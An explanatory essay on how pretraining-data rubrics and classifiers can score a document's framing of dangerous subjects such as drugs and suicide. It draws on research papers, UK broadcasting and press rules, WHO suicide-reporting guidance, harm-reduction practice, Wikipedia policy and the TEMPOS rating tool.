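# Scoring documents for responsible treatment of sensitive and dangerous subjects

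## What does it mean to score how a document treats a dangerous subject?

Developers first train a language model on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text collected mostly from the public web, and later tune the model to follow instructions. They usually score web pages, by the million or the billion, to decide which ones go into the corpus and in what form. Many of these scores measure quality, such as how much a reader could learn from a page. Others concern danger, and the simplest of those depend only on the subject, such as whether a page is about drugs or weapons. Fewer scores are meant to measure how the writer treats the subject, which is harder.

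Suppose three pages discuss the same opioid. The first is a historian's account of the epidemic it caused, covering the marketing, the deaths and the court cases. The second is a clinic's leaflet advising people who already use the drug never to use it alone and explaining how to recognise an overdose. The third is a forum post whose writer calls the drug the best thing that ever happened to them and urges readers to try it. A filter that searches for the drug's name would either keep all three or drop all three. A rubric, which is a set of written criteria that a person or a model uses to score a document, can distinguish between them if it considers whether the writer is explaining, reporting, criticising, warning, reducing harm or endorsing. Newspaper editors and public-health bodies have long made such judgements about framing by hand, but never for billions of pages.

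Filters that label documents only safe or toxic have the same problem as keyword filters. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) gives the example of a medical article on suicide prevention, which such a filter may flag because it contains the term "self-harm".

### How a corpus gets its scores

Scoring starts with a written rubric that sets out the possible scores, what earns each one, and how to settle borderline cases. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric of about 8,000 words that covers 18 properties of a document, from writing quality to safety. The team revised it over roughly two weeks of trial labelling.

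People or a strong general-purpose model then apply the rubric to only a sample of pages, because labelling them all would cost too much. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller et al., 2026) estimated that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu, a large corpus of educational web pages, would cost about $46 million at the prices of Google's Gemini Flash model. Developers therefore use the labelled sample to train a classifier, a much smaller program that learns to predict the label from the text, and run it on the remaining pages. Some teams run several classifiers in sequence. *LittleLearner* used a very cheap classifier first and kept one that was fifty times as expensive to run for the roughly 266 million documents that had passed the earlier checks.

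Small models make the last step fast. Idahl and colleagues ran a 4-billion-parameter labelling model on 3,936 GPUs and labelled about 500 million documents in roughly three and a half hours. They have released more than three billion sets of labels in all.

A classifier trained this way also learns the mistakes of whoever labelled the sample. Idahl and colleagues checked their models against the labels of a larger model, Gemini 3 Pro, and acknowledge that this test would miss errors common to both. Content filters on the commercial models they used as labellers sometimes blocked the labelling of problematic documents, so the team had to label a small number by hand. Automatic labelling is therefore most likely to fail on the pages for which a safety score matters most.

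Once a page has a score, developers can keep it as it is, remove it, or rewrite it so that the information survives and the new text explains the harm, which researchers call recontextualisation. They can also insert a tag, a special token that marks the text as potentially unsafe, so that the finished model can steer away from writing anything similar. Or they can change the page's weight, which means showing it to the model more or less often than other pages. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), the study that produced the SafeLM models, combined rewriting and tagging with invented dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. According to *What Are They Filtering Out?*, a survey by Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), the developers of Meta's Llama 3 detected toxic text without removing it and used the labels at a later stage. The choice affects how much a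 wrong score matters, because the model can still learn from a page with a mistaken tag or a reduced weight, but not from one that was removed by mistake.

### What the word "safe" runs together

Idahl and colleagues object to single quality scores because one number mixes several properties, but their own five-level safety scale does the same. The best level is for text that suits every setting, including workplaces. The middle level, for text that is not safe for work, groups pornography with graphic medical descriptions. The level below that covers hate speech, the promotion of self-harm and dangerous how-to guides. According to the guidelines, context, intent and audience all matter, but the labeller still has to return one value. The 0-to-5 scale behind SafeLM has the same drawback.

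The word can refer to at least five properties. The subject is what a document is about, and the framing is how the writer presents it. Endorsement, the kind of framing that worries developers most, means presenting a harmful act as good, admirable or worth doing. Operational detail is information specific and complete enough to help a reader carry out a harmful act. Suitability for children depends largely on explicitness, language and how upsetting the material is. The table applies these properties to the three invented pages and to a fourth on the same subject, a dry technical note on how to manufacture the drug.

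| Invented page | Framing | Endorsement | Operational detail | Suitable for children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of the epidemic | Reporting, explaining | No | Little or none | Older children, perhaps |
| Clinic leaflet | Reducing harm | No | Some, all of it about lowering risk | No |
| Forum post | Endorsing | Yes | None | No |
| Manufacturing note | Explaining | No | A great deal | Nothing upsetting in the language |

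The forum post and the manufacturing note show why endorsement and operational detail need separate scores. The post is enthusiastic but would not help anyone obtain or make anything. The note contains no praise, so a rubric that scored only tone would not flag it. The leaflet is harder to score. It is an example of harm reduction, advice that lowers the danger of a risky activity without requiring that it stop, and it has to include some practical information about drug use to be useful. A frank page on overdose may be wrong for a nine-year-old but still be what a model that answers adults' medical questions should learn from. Idahl and colleagues record the intended audience in its own field, with separate values for children and teenagers.

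Mendu and colleagues make some of these distinctions by sorting pages into safe, topical and toxic, where a topical page discusses a harm and a toxic page promotes or commits it. This keeps the history, and probably the leaflet, from being labeled toxic. But the toxic label covers both the promotion of violence and instructions for self-harm, so it doesn't distinguish endorsement from operational detail.

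### Use and mention

The older distinction in philosophy of language between using a word and mentioning it helps with part of the problem. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with the word "bananas". Someone who writes that bananas have a peel uses the word to talk about fruit. Someone who writes that "bananas" has seven letters, or that Dan said "bananas", mentions it. Students of logic learn early not to confuse the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on quotation repeats Donald Davidson's memory of the "stern sermon" on the subject that came with his first lessons.

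With harmful language, the difference is whether a writer asserts the words or only quotes or discusses them. Gligorić and colleagues list people whose work requires them to mention such words: journalists and researchers who report on hateful material, teachers, and lawyers who must quote a threat in court. Gligorić and colleagues study counterspeech, online replies that oppose hateful or false claims and often repeat a claim to reject it. Software cannot rely on quotation marks to identify quoted words, because people often leave them out in informal writing.

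The distinction works best where the harm lies in the assertion, as with a slur or a false claim about a vaccine. It is less useful for the drug pages. The clinic asserts every sentence of its leaflet without endorsing drug use. A reporter who printed a complete manufacturing recipe inside quotation marks would only be mentioning it, but readers could still follow it.

### Measuring a filter and measuring a model

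Suppose that 30 of 1,000 pages endorse drug use, and that a classifier flags 40 pages, 24 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged pages that deserved the flag, here 24 out of 40, or 60%. Recall is the share of pages deserving a flag that the classifier found, here 24 out of 30, or 80%. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is about 0.69 here and falls sharply if either is poor. Kappa and alpha, also used in this literature, measure how far raters agree with one another beyond chance. The classifier wrongly flagged 16 pages, and at the same rate, removing flagged pages from a corpus of a billion would lose 16 million that didn't deserve the flag. These would hardly be a random sample, since the pages easiest to confuse with endorsements of drug use are other pages about drugs.

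Developers usually have to give up some precision for recall, or the reverse, and whether caution means favoring precision or recall depends on which pages they are counting. Li and colleagues wanted a corpus with nothing beyond the fifth grade of American schooling. On their main test set, their filter let through none of the more advanced passages but kept only about 35% of the suitable ones. They describe this as putting precision first, because they count the pages they keep. Maini and colleagues gave each page the higher of two classifiers' danger scores and accepted more false alarms. They describe this as putting recall first, because they count the pages they want to catch. Li and colleagues threw away suitable pages, while Maini and colleagues rewrote or tagged unsafe text instead of simply discarding it, and so did the same to some harmless pages.

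The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Benign fine-tuning is further training on harmless data unrelated to safety, such as school mathematics, which can still weaken a model's refusals. Researchers often measure the attack success rate again after benign fine-tuning because differences between models may not appear until then. In experiments by Maini and colleagues, every model complied with almost no harmful requests immediately after safety training. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the rate for the conventionally pretrained model nearly quadrupled.

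### The cost of removing a subject, and of keeping everything

The best-documented case of crude removal is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Its makers excluded every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) grouped 100,000 of the excluded pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, or legal and political subjects, and the excluded pages included legislative debates on same-sex marriage. The list also removed 42% of the pages that a dialect model classed as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues advise against using such lists at all.

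Other filters also miss some kinds of harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models, found eight kinds of strategy for excluding harmful text, and tried seven filters on samples of the web. The word list used for C4 caught mostly sexual terms, while a list built from hate speech caught terms connected with racism and misogyny. The C4 list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. Filtering for quality is no substitute for filtering for harm, since one quality filter discarded about 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

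A filter that removes pages by subject can discard more news, medicine and criticism than toxic material. Mendu and colleagues labelled a million pages from each of three sources, distinguishing toxic pages from topical ones, which cover harmful subjects for purposes such as news, medicine or criticism. In C4, 6.8% of pages were topical and 2.1% were toxic; in FineWeb, another large web corpus, 10.6% were topical and 3.9% were toxic. Removing every page on a harmful subject from either corpus would therefore discard roughly three topical pages for each toxic one. The ratio is lower in Common Crawl, the raw web archive from which such corpora come, where 3.4% of pages were topical and 4.1% were toxic.

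Removing unsafe pages from training data can also fail to make a model safer. When Maini and colleagues trained a model only on pages with the safest score, attacks on it succeeded 43.8% of the time after benign fine-tuning, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that a model never trained on unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one comparison between small models, and the filter was strict enough to exclude pages for mild swearing.

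Keeping everything also has drawbacks. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters each on a fixed amount of clean text plus varying amounts of posts from the forum 4chan, from none up to a quarter of the total. The more 4chan a model had seen, the more toxic its own writing became. It also became better at recognising toxicity and, up to a point, easier to steer away from toxic output by adjusting its internal activity as it wrote. This is evidence that some exposure to toxic text is useful, but 4chan posts have very little careful framing, so it remains unclear whether better-framed pages would have worked as well.

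*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering out text about biological threats produced models that lacked the dangerous knowledge and did not easily regain it when someone tampered with them. Filtering out toxic or generally harmful text has given no such lasting protection against toxic output or attempts to comply with harmful requests. The paper conjectures that this is because a model can be rude or compliant without any particular knowledge, but cannot help build a weapon without the relevant facts. If that is right, removal suits operational detail far better than it suits endorsement.

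## What do newsrooms, public-health bodies and encyclopedias ask of writers?

Editors and regulators had to distinguish reporting a danger from promoting it long before language models existed, and several have published their rules. British rules are especially useful because different bodies oversee broadcasting, newspapers and film, and the newspaper regulator also publishes its decisions on individual complaints. The World Health Organization (WHO) advises journalists worldwide on reporting suicide, and Wikipedia's volunteer editors have written their own policy.

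A labeller could check a single web page against many of these rules, but not those about the hour of a broadcast, the placing of a story on a front page or the way a reporter approaches a bereaved family, because text scraped from the web rarely records such details.

### Broadcasting

Ofcom regulates television and radio in the United Kingdom, and its code also binds the BBC, including its on-demand programmes. Ofcom's *Section three* (2024) covers crime, *Section two* (2021) covers harm and offence, and *Section one* (2021) adds stricter rules to protect people under eighteen. The table restates some of these rules as tests for a page.

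| Rule | Test for a page | What can excuse it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, incitement | Is it likely to encourage or incite crime or disorder? | Nothing, though context affects how likely that is |
| 3.4, criminal technique | Does it give essential details that could enable a crime? | Editorial justification |
| 2.4, dangerous behaviour | Does it condone or glamorise violent, dangerous or seriously antisocial behaviour, and is it also likely to encourage copying? | Nothing, though context counts in the judgement |
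| 2.5, suicide and self-harm | Does it include a method? | Editorial justification and context, both together |
| 1.10, drugs, in programmes made for children | Does it feature drug use at all? | Strong editorial justification |
| 1.10, drugs, in other programmes that many under-eighteens will see | Does it condone, encourage or glamorise drug use? | Editorial justification |

Rule 3.1 covers encouragement, and rule 3.4 covers technique. Of the invented drug pages in the previous section, the forum post would be a problem under rule 3.1 and the manufacturing note under rule 3.4.

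Rule 3.1 has no exception, but Ofcom tells broadcasters that portraying crime, or even incitement to crime, is not automatically a breach. That depends on how likely the material is to encourage crime, given the programme's purpose, the speaker's standing and whether anyone challenges what the speaker says. An uncritical interview with an authoritative figure who calls for violence carries more risk than the same words in a programme that examines them. A labeller can judge much of this from the text, including whether a quoted call to violence goes unchallenged, but may not know how much authority the speaker has with the page's readers.

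Rule 2.4 is harder to break because it joins two conditions with "and". A ballad in praise of a highwayman glamorises robbery but is unlikely to encourage anyone to commit it. A rubric that scored only glamorisation would mark down the ballad and a good deal of other literature. The rule also applies to programmes "taken together", so several that are acceptable individually may break it as a group. A classifier that reads pages one at a time cannot apply that part of the rule, although a developer could limit how many such pages enter the corpus.

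Ofcom's rules on drugs vary with the age of the audience. Programmes made primarily for children may not cover drugs without a strong reason, and other programmes shown before nine in the evening should generally avoid the subject. After nine, if many under-eighteens are likely to be watching, a programme may show drug use as long as it doesn't condone, encourage or glamorise it. Ofcom therefore comes close to filtering by subject for the youngest viewers, while for older ones it judges how the programme presents drug use.

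The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which gives films their age ratings, makes a similar adjustment for suicide and self-harm. It permits more detail in a film rated 15, provided that the film as a whole does not endorse or encourage either. A portrayal that is still more detailed, or whose message is ambiguous or misleading, will probably need an 18 rating. The board may go beyond choosing a rating and intervene if a film either promotes suicide or presents particularly dangerous new information about it.

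When Ofcom consulted on its code, broadcasters debated a principle about material that might enable viewers or listeners to commit crime. Capital Radio, a commercial broadcaster, replied that anyone who mentioned on air that they were going on holiday would be telling burglars about an empty house. The current section on crime has no such principle, and rule 3.4 covers only the "essential details" of criminal techniques. Capital Radio's objection would apply even more strongly to a rubric for web pages, since almost any page on chemistry, locks or medicine could help a little with some crime. It is more useful to consider whether a would-be offender without the page would still lack something they needed.

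### Editorial justification and excessive detail

Ofcom's rules on drugs, imitable violence, suicide methods and criminal technique all use the phrase "editorial justification". Ofcom explains "context" at some length, but the three sections do not define this phrase. It always introduces an exception, in which the broadcaster may include such material only by showing that the programme needs it. That need depends on what the programme is trying to explain, not on how dangerous the material is, so an editor has to weigh the need against the danger. On hate speech and abuse, Ofcom says explicitly that a greater risk of harm or offence calls for more justification from the context.

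Context in this code includes the channel, the hour, the programmes before and after, the likely audience and the effect on people who come across the material unawares. A labeller reading a scraped page can't see the hour or the neighbouring programmes, but can often still infer the likely audience, since a page from a pharmacology journal seldom looks like a post on a teenagers' forum.

The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which regulates newspapers and magazines in the UK, has a more practical version of the same test. It enforces the Editors' Code, which restricts "excessive detail" about methods of suicide. Under IPSO's *Reporting on suicide*, updated in 2023, a detail is excessive if readers don't need it to understand the events, though one that is central to a coroner's conclusion about the cause of death may be acceptable. IPSO advises editors to identify each piece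 of information about the method, consider why they would publish it and how it will appear, especially online, and be ready to explain their decision. A labeller could similarly find each detail that would help someone carry out the act and check whether the account would make sense without it.

IPSO's rulings show how small the difference between an acceptable and an unacceptable report can be. In 2018 two local newspapers reported the same death from an overdose. Both named the substance and wrote that a high level of it could be fatal. One also printed how much the woman had taken, what she had mixed it with and how much would kill. IPSO's complaints committee ruled against that newspaper because those details were enough to help someone imitate the death, and it rejected the complaint about the other. The two reports shared their subject and presumably most of their vocabulary, and the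 committee did not base its ruling on tone. A classifier that had learned only topic and tone would probably give them the same score.

In a 2020 case the committee cleared a report that named a toxic substance but left out the amount, the preparation and how to obtain it. The newspaper had argued that it could not record the official cause of death accurately without the name. But the committee ruled against another newspaper for naming the household object a man had used, even though that newspaper said it was trying to end local rumours. The decisions fit together better if the test is how much a reader could do with the name alone, rather than whether something was named. A reader could do very little with the name of the substance, but much more with the name of an object already in the home.

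Both newspapers took their information from inquests, which are public hearings, and the Editors' Code protects the right to report them. IPSO gives good reasons for that protection. A report can clear up suspicion about a death, or draw attention to circumstances that will cause more deaths if nobody acts. The ruling about the household object shows that the protection has limits. It also counters the argument that a web page adds no danger because its contents are already public.

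The Editors' Code is much less strict about framing. IPSO advises against romanticising suicide or using sensational language, and suggests that editors may find it helpful to include a support organisation's contact details, but none of this is part of the code. A newspaper could publish an overly sentimental report with no helpline number and still comply with the clause on suicide. Ofcom's rule 2.4, by contrast, makes glamorisation part of a binding test. IPSO also accepts that research cannot quantify the risk from any individual detail, so editors, and ultimately the committee, must use their judgement.

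### Guidance on reporting suicide

WHO and the International Association for Suicide Prevention wrote their guide for journalists to prevent deaths, and it is stricter than either regulator's rules. WHO's *Preventing suicide* (2023) lists six things to do and eight to avoid. Several concern placement, interviews or the welfare of reporters. The rest reduce to a handful of questions about a page that reports a suicide:

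- Does it describe the method, or name or picture the place?
- Does it make the death seem romantic, normal or a solution to problems?
- Does it blame a single cause?
- Does it repeat what the person wrote in a note?
- Does it tell a reader in crisis where to find help?

WHO advises journalists to leave out the kind, quantity or combination of drugs that a person took, any brand name, and how the person got them. If an editor decides to mention a method anyway, it should appear once, in the middle of the story, in the most general terms. The report that IPSO cleared in 2020 would not meet this standard, because it named the substance. A newspaper can follow both bodies, since IPSO decides when a rule has been broken and WHO recommends what a careful newspaper would do, but someone writing a rubric has to choose one of the two thresholds.

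Samaritans, a charity that runs a helpline in the UK and Ireland, gives similar advice in *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026). It asks journalists to avoid mentioning methods, even by a one-word category, and never to describe one as quick, painless or effective. It also warns that a hopeful story about someone who survived and recovered can still lead to imitation if it mentions the method or the place. Samaritans worries about methods in particular because most people who attempt suicide survive and have a second chance to find support. The most lethal methods leave no such chance, so reports that spread knowledge of them can increase deaths.

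Both guides rely on research that links detailed or prominent coverage to more suicides, and links stories of people who came through a crisis to fewer. Ofcom is more cautious about the evidence. In guidance that Samaritans reproduces, the regulator says it is always difficult to prove causality, and explains rule 2.5 as a response to continued concern about the effect on vulnerable people. Such a precaution is easier to accept because a report of a death usually loses little by leaving out the method.

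WHO also advises against lists of myths and facts, because readers tend to remember the myths. It prefers that journalists lead with the facts and leave out the myths where they can. A rubric that distinguishes use from mention would not penalize such a list, but the WHO guide treats repeating a myth as a risk in itself.

Information about help is the easiest of these points for a classifier to detect. WHO asks for it at the end of every story about suicide, or preferably at the beginning, with only a few services listed so that readers aren't overwhelmed. But a page that gives a helpline number may also describe a method in full a few lines earlier. A classifier trained on carefully edited journalism could easily learn to rate such a page as responsible because it includes the number.

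WHO encourages journalists to include some practical detail, such as how people coped with suicidal thoughts, how they found help and how others supported them. It also warns that too many reports in one community can do harm, even when they are educational. Like Ofcom's phrase about programmes "taken together", this warning concerns quantity, which a score for one page cannot take into account.

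### Harm reduction

Drug services write for readers who may keep using drugs whatever anyone tells them. They can include more in their leaflets than the invented clinic does, such as which substances are dangerous together and what to do until help arrives. They may also discuss amounts, because illegal drugs vary in strength and people lose their tolerance after a break.

A newspaper reporting a drug death would seldom print most of what an overdose leaflet contains. The report would be complete without that information, so an editor who applied IPSO's test for suicide to drug deaths would cut it. Under Ofcom's rule 1.10, a children's programme could include it only with strong justification. The WHO guide contrasts most sharply with the leaflet, because it advises journalists to leave out quantities and combinations of drugs, which are the details the leaflet most needs.

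WHO's advice is about reports of suicide, so it does not directly contradict the leaflet. They conflict when somebody turns the advice into a general criterion, such as a penalty for any mention of drug quantities or combinations, because the leaflet would then lose marks for its most useful sentences. Dropping the criterion is also risky. A warning that two substances are dangerous together protects readers who want to stay alive, but it could also inform a reader who wants to die, and careful wording cannot fully separate those effects.

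A practical detail fits harm reduction if it lowers the danger for someone who is going to take the risk anyway. Advice on recognising an overdose clearly does this, but a method of manufacture doesn't, because it makes the activity possible. Some details both lower the danger and make the activity possible, and a labeller would have to judge which effect is larger.

Drug services usually avoid condemning their readers, since people who feel judged may stop reading or stay away from the clinic. A labeller looking for pages that "condone" drug use could mistake this restraint for approval. Ofcom's exception for editorial justification would probably protect a health programme that gave the same advice as a drug service's leaflet, but a rubric that borrowed the word "condone" without the exception would not protect the leaflet.

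### Encyclopedias

Wikipedia's policy on what Wikipedia is not includes the rule that Wikipedia is not censored. Articles may contain material that some readers find extremely offensive, and that is generally not enough reason to remove it. Editors do remove material that breaks United States law or Wikipedia's other policies, such as those on neutrality and biographies of living people. Applied to scoring, the rule means that a page should not be marked down because someone objects to its subject or finds it upsetting.

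The other rule is that Wikipedia is not an instruction manual. An article may describe how people use or do something, but it should not use the imperative to tell the reader how to do it. In the policy's medical example, an editor should change an instruction not to give aspirin into a statement that WHO advises against it. This hardly changes the content but shows who gives the advice.

This rule works well for style but would be a poor test of safety. An editor could turn a recipe for an explosive into a description of how people make it, and the result would be just as useful to someone who wanted to follow it. The clinic's leaflet would fail because it consists almost entirely of instructions. The policy applies equally to cookery, travel tips and video-game guides, and it sends writers of such material to sister projects such as Wikibooks, where how-to guides may be welcome. It was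 never meant to separate dangerous instructions from harmless ones, so a safety rubric that borrowed it would also have to penalise harmless material such as bread recipes.

Another part of the same policy is more helpful on how much detail to include. A Wikipedia article should be a summary of accepted knowledge, not "a complete exposition of all possible details", and information does not belong there merely because it is true or useful. An article on a poison can therefore explain what it does to the body, who used it and how investigators detected it without fully describing how to prepare it. Editors apply this rule to keep articles balanced and readable. It also tends to keep out the last steps a would-be poisoner would need, though it does not guarantee this.

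The policy also forbids advocacy of any kind, so an article may not promote a drug or campaign against it. Articles may report on campaigns, but only from a neutral point of view. They also may not read like advice columns, whether legal, medical or otherwise, which leaves little room for the direct appeals to seek help that WHO wants in every story about suicide.

Wikipedia's newcomer's manual explains that the project refuses to censor because it aims to inform people of all kinds, in all cultures. Readers from different cultures disagree about which subjects are offensive, and an encyclopedia that tried to satisfy all of them would have to leave out a great deal of history, medicine and art. The policy cites Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, who said that a university's job is to make students safe for ideas rather than ideas safe for students. This argument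 is persuasive when the concern is offence, but much less so for operational detail, where the concern is what a reader might do with the information.

### Where a rubric has to choose

| | Broadcasting and newspaper rules | Guidance on reporting suicide | Harm reduction | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail of method | Only what the story needs | Leave it out, or mention it once in general terms | Include what lowers the danger | Describe and summarise, without instructing |
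| Glamorisation | Barred in broadcasts if likely to encourage copying; a matter of advice for newspapers | Avoid it, and avoid making suicide seem normal | Avoid it, but don't condemn the reader | No advocacy for or against |
| Context | Purpose, challenge and audience can justify difficult material | Explain that causes are complex; good framing does not make a method safe | Relate advice to how people actually use drugs | Neutral and in proportion |
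| Help offered | Optional for newspapers | Expected in every story | The purpose of the page | Not required, and advice columns barred |
| Intended reader | The likely audience, with extra care for children | The most vulnerable person who may see it | Someone already taking the risk | Anyone, in any culture |

The traditions agree most closely that writers should not present a dangerous act as admirable. They differ on what writers should do instead. Ofcom counts it in a programme's favour if somebody challenges a speaker who advocates crime. Wikipedia's editors would remove an article's own denunciation of drug use as readily as praise for it. A rubric that gave its highest score to pages that condemn the harm they discuss would rank a sermon against heroin above a good encyclopedia article, and probably above a clinic's leaflet too. It seems better to penalise endorsement without requiring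 condemnation.

Normalisation is harder to score because the guidance differs by subject. Samaritans asks writers not to present suicide as an understandable response to a crisis, because a reader in distress may come to see it as a reasonable option. Drug services often want to make drug use easier to talk about, so that people will ask for help before something goes wrong. A general criterion against "normalising harmful behaviour" would penalise a matter-of-fact tone in both settings, even though it can be deliberate good practice when writing about drugs.

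These traditions disagree most about how much detail to give, and each has a good reason for its choice. Broadcasters reach a mixed audience, including people who come across a programme by accident, but the public also has a right to know about crime and its causes. They respect both concerns by asking whether the story needs a detail. Suicide-prevention bodies cannot tell which readers are in crisis. They want the method left out because publishing it may lead to a death, and most readers lose almost nothing without it. Drug services write for people who are already at risk and who would still have the drug if the advice were withheld. Wikipedia's readers share no standard of what is acceptable, so any rule based on offence would impose one group's standard on the rest.

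These reasons depend on the subject, which suggests that a rubric should not apply the same rule on detail to every subject. WHO's rule suits suicide methods because an account of a death rarely needs them. The same rule would harm pages about drug safety, where the detail is often the warning. For criminal techniques, Ofcom's test of essential details is probably the most workable of these rules, because it lets a writer explain that a crime happened and roughly how.

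Editorial rules transfer least well to a pretraining corpus when they depend on the intended reader. An editor can schedule a programme after nine o'clock or give a leaflet only to adults who need it, but a model trained on the leaflet may later answer a nurse, a drug user or a child. Developers can still adjust those answers in later training, which is an argument for allowing frank health advice into the corpus and applying the stricter, audience-based rules to what the model writes. The argument weakens for operational detail about the gravest harms, because the developer would be relying on the model never to repeat it to the wrong person.

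## Have editorial rules been turned into reliable scores?

Public-health researchers have tested this most directly, because they score news reports of suicide against guidance like WHO's. Many use yes/no checklists. For *Fidelity assessment of the suicide reporting guidelines in Korean newspapers*, two researchers marked guideline items as present or absent in 368 articles from five newspapers, and acknowledged having to rely on subjective judgement. A yes/no checklist also gives the same mark to a passing mention of a suicide method and a graphic description of it. Sorensen, Lien and colleagues (2022) raise this objection in *The Tool for Evaluating Media Portrayals of Suicide (TEMPOS)* and offer a three-level scale instead.

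### TEMPOS, item by item

Santa Clara County in California developed TEMPOS with Stanford's psychiatry department after two clusters of youth suicides. A federal study of 246 reports about those deaths had found that only 17% mentioned any source of help, and the county had no standard way to check whether coverage was improving.

Stanford's *Tool for Evaluating Media Portrayals of Suicide* has ten items, which the team drew from American reporting recommendations. A report earns 2 points on an item for following the advice fully, 1 for following it partly and 0 for not following it. The tool defines all thirty possible item scores. For example, a report earns 2 for leaving out the suicide method, 1 for naming it briefly and 0 for describing it in detail. Raters leave out any item that does not apply, add up the points and divide by the maximum. Before adopting the scale, the team tried it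 on five articles, revised it, sent it to five outside experts and tried it again on ten more articles.

Sorensen and colleagues then applied it to 220 American articles from June 2018, when the designer Kate Spade and the chef Anthony Bourdain died by suicide within three days of each other. The lead author and one of five other raters independently scored each article. Their scores matched 81% of the time, and the average kappa was 0.62. The version of kappa in the table gives partial credit when two raters are only one level apart.

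| Item | What earns a zero | Same score | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide note | Sharing what it said | 97% | 0.98 |
| Method and scene | Describing them in detail | 92% | 0.94 |
| Images | Showing the place or method | 92% | 0.83 |
| Sources of help | Giving none | 81% | 0.74 |
| Stigmatising language | Wording that implies crime, judgement or success | 83% | 0.59 |
| Reasons and risk factors | Blaming one cause, or speculating | 77% | 0.57 |
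| Framing | Presenting suicide as acceptable or inevitable | 74% | 0.51 |
| Factual information | Clear speculation, or badly informed sources | 68% | 0.45 |
| Sensational language | Shocking or provocative wording | 73% | 0.38 |
| Glamorisation | Mostly glamorising the death | 76% | 0.17 |

Raters agreed most on items where they could point to something in the article, such as a phone number or a sentence from a note. They agreed least on glamorisation, the item closest to endorsement and so the one a developer would most like to reuse.

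The sample partly explains that poor result. Very few of the articles glamorised suicide, and the average score on the item was 1.79 out of 2. If four in five articles earn a 2 and the rest earn a 1, two people scoring at random in those proportions will agree about 68% of the time. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so it stays low when raters do only slightly better than that. But the raw agreement was also below average, so the rarity of glamorisation can't fully explain the result. A sample of web pages with more real enthusiasm for dangerous acts might produce a higher kappa, since a forum post urging people to try a drug is easier to recognise than a tribute that goes slightly too far.

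The definitions may have caused some of the other disagreements. On framing, a report earns the middle score of 1 if it neither presents suicide as an escape nor explains that it is preventable, but also if it does some of both. The item on factual information has the same problem. A rubric for web pages would do better to record good and bad features separately, so that "neither" and "both" are scored differently.

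A more serious weakness of the total score, which Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that every item counts equally. An article that described the method in full but did everything else perfectly would earn 18 points out of 20, or 90%, the same as an article whose only fault was the lack of a helpline number. A safety filter should treat these two articles differently.

TEMPOS also worked less well on articles about suicide in general, such as reports on national trends, than on reports of one person's death, and much of the web's material on suicide is general. Agreement between raters also does not show that they are measuring the right thing. A reviewer of the first draft of *The Tool for Evaluating Media Portrayals of Suicide (TEMPOS)* complained in a published review that it contained little on validity beyond the agreement figures.

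### Language models as raters

In *Applying language models for suicide prevention*, Elyoseph, Levkovich and colleagues (2025) had two psychology students and two language models, ChatGPT-4 and Claude Opus, score the same 40 Hebrew-language articles from two Israeli newspapers on a 15-item checklist based on WHO's guidance. The team added up the scores for thirteen items, leaving out one on images and one on whether the story appeared on the front page.

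The intraclass correlation measures how closely raters' numerical scores match, with 1 meaning a perfect match. It was 0.92 between the two students, 0.81 and 0.87 between ChatGPT-4 and each student, and 0.73 and 0.78 between Claude and each student. Agreement was lowest between the two models, at 0.68, and with only 40 articles the plausible range for that figure is 0.27 to 0.85.

These figures describe total scores, and two raters can reach the same total while disagreeing on individual items. If one rater marks an article down only for describing the method and another only for glorifying the death, their totals match even though they disagree about both items. The study is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge any particular feature, and even weaker evidence that it can judge glorification, which was one of thirteen items.

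Splitting the totals into four groups of items partly shows where the raters differed. Their scores did not differ significantly on prevention (warning signs and information about help). They differed most clearly on prominence (the headline and whether the person was a celebrity) and complexity (hints that a life event or social position explains the death). Claude gave lower scores on both, but it is hard to know whether that made it stricter, because the paper treats low totals as poor compliance in one place and a high complexity score as severity in another.

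Both models are now old, but later work has not removed the difficulty. *A Scalable AI-Based System for Evaluating and Enhancing Responsible Media Coverage* (Levi-Belz and Elyoseph, 2026) tested a newer system on 120 articles in English, Hebrew and French and reported an agreement of 0.77 with human raters, again on the overall assessment. When the system rewrote the articles, average adherence rose from about 45% to about 85%. This resembles recontextualisation, and a new group of human raters confirmed the improvement, which is more convincing than having the system score its own rewrites. But an article that adheres better may no longer be accurate, and an editor can raise a checklist score considerably just by deleting a method and adding a phone number.

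In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), people and models checked 17 rheumatology papers against STROBE, a list of what a report of an observational study should contain. The models, which included ChatGPT-5.2, agreed completely with the human reviewers on standard formatting elements and less well on complex questions of method. This pattern across items resembles the one in TEMPOS, though the sample is small and the subject is very different.

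### Do the scored features affect readers?

Even perfect agreement between raters would not show that the feature they scored affects anyone. Sorensen and colleagues refer to more than 150 studies and reviews documenting a link between media reporting and later suicides, often called the Werther effect after Goethe's novel. They report that there were 16% more suicides than expected in the three months after the actor Robin Williams died in 2014, with the greatest increase among males over 30 and in deaths by the method he had used.

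Comparing the count with an expected number cannot rule out other causes, since anything else that changed in those months would also affect the count. The match in method makes imitation more likely, because a general rise in distress would not obviously favour one method. The match is weaker evidence about the effect of wording. According to Sorensen and colleagues, suicides rise more when most of the coverage is sensational or includes details of the method, but also when coverage is more extensive and prominent. A famous person's death tends to bring all of these at once.

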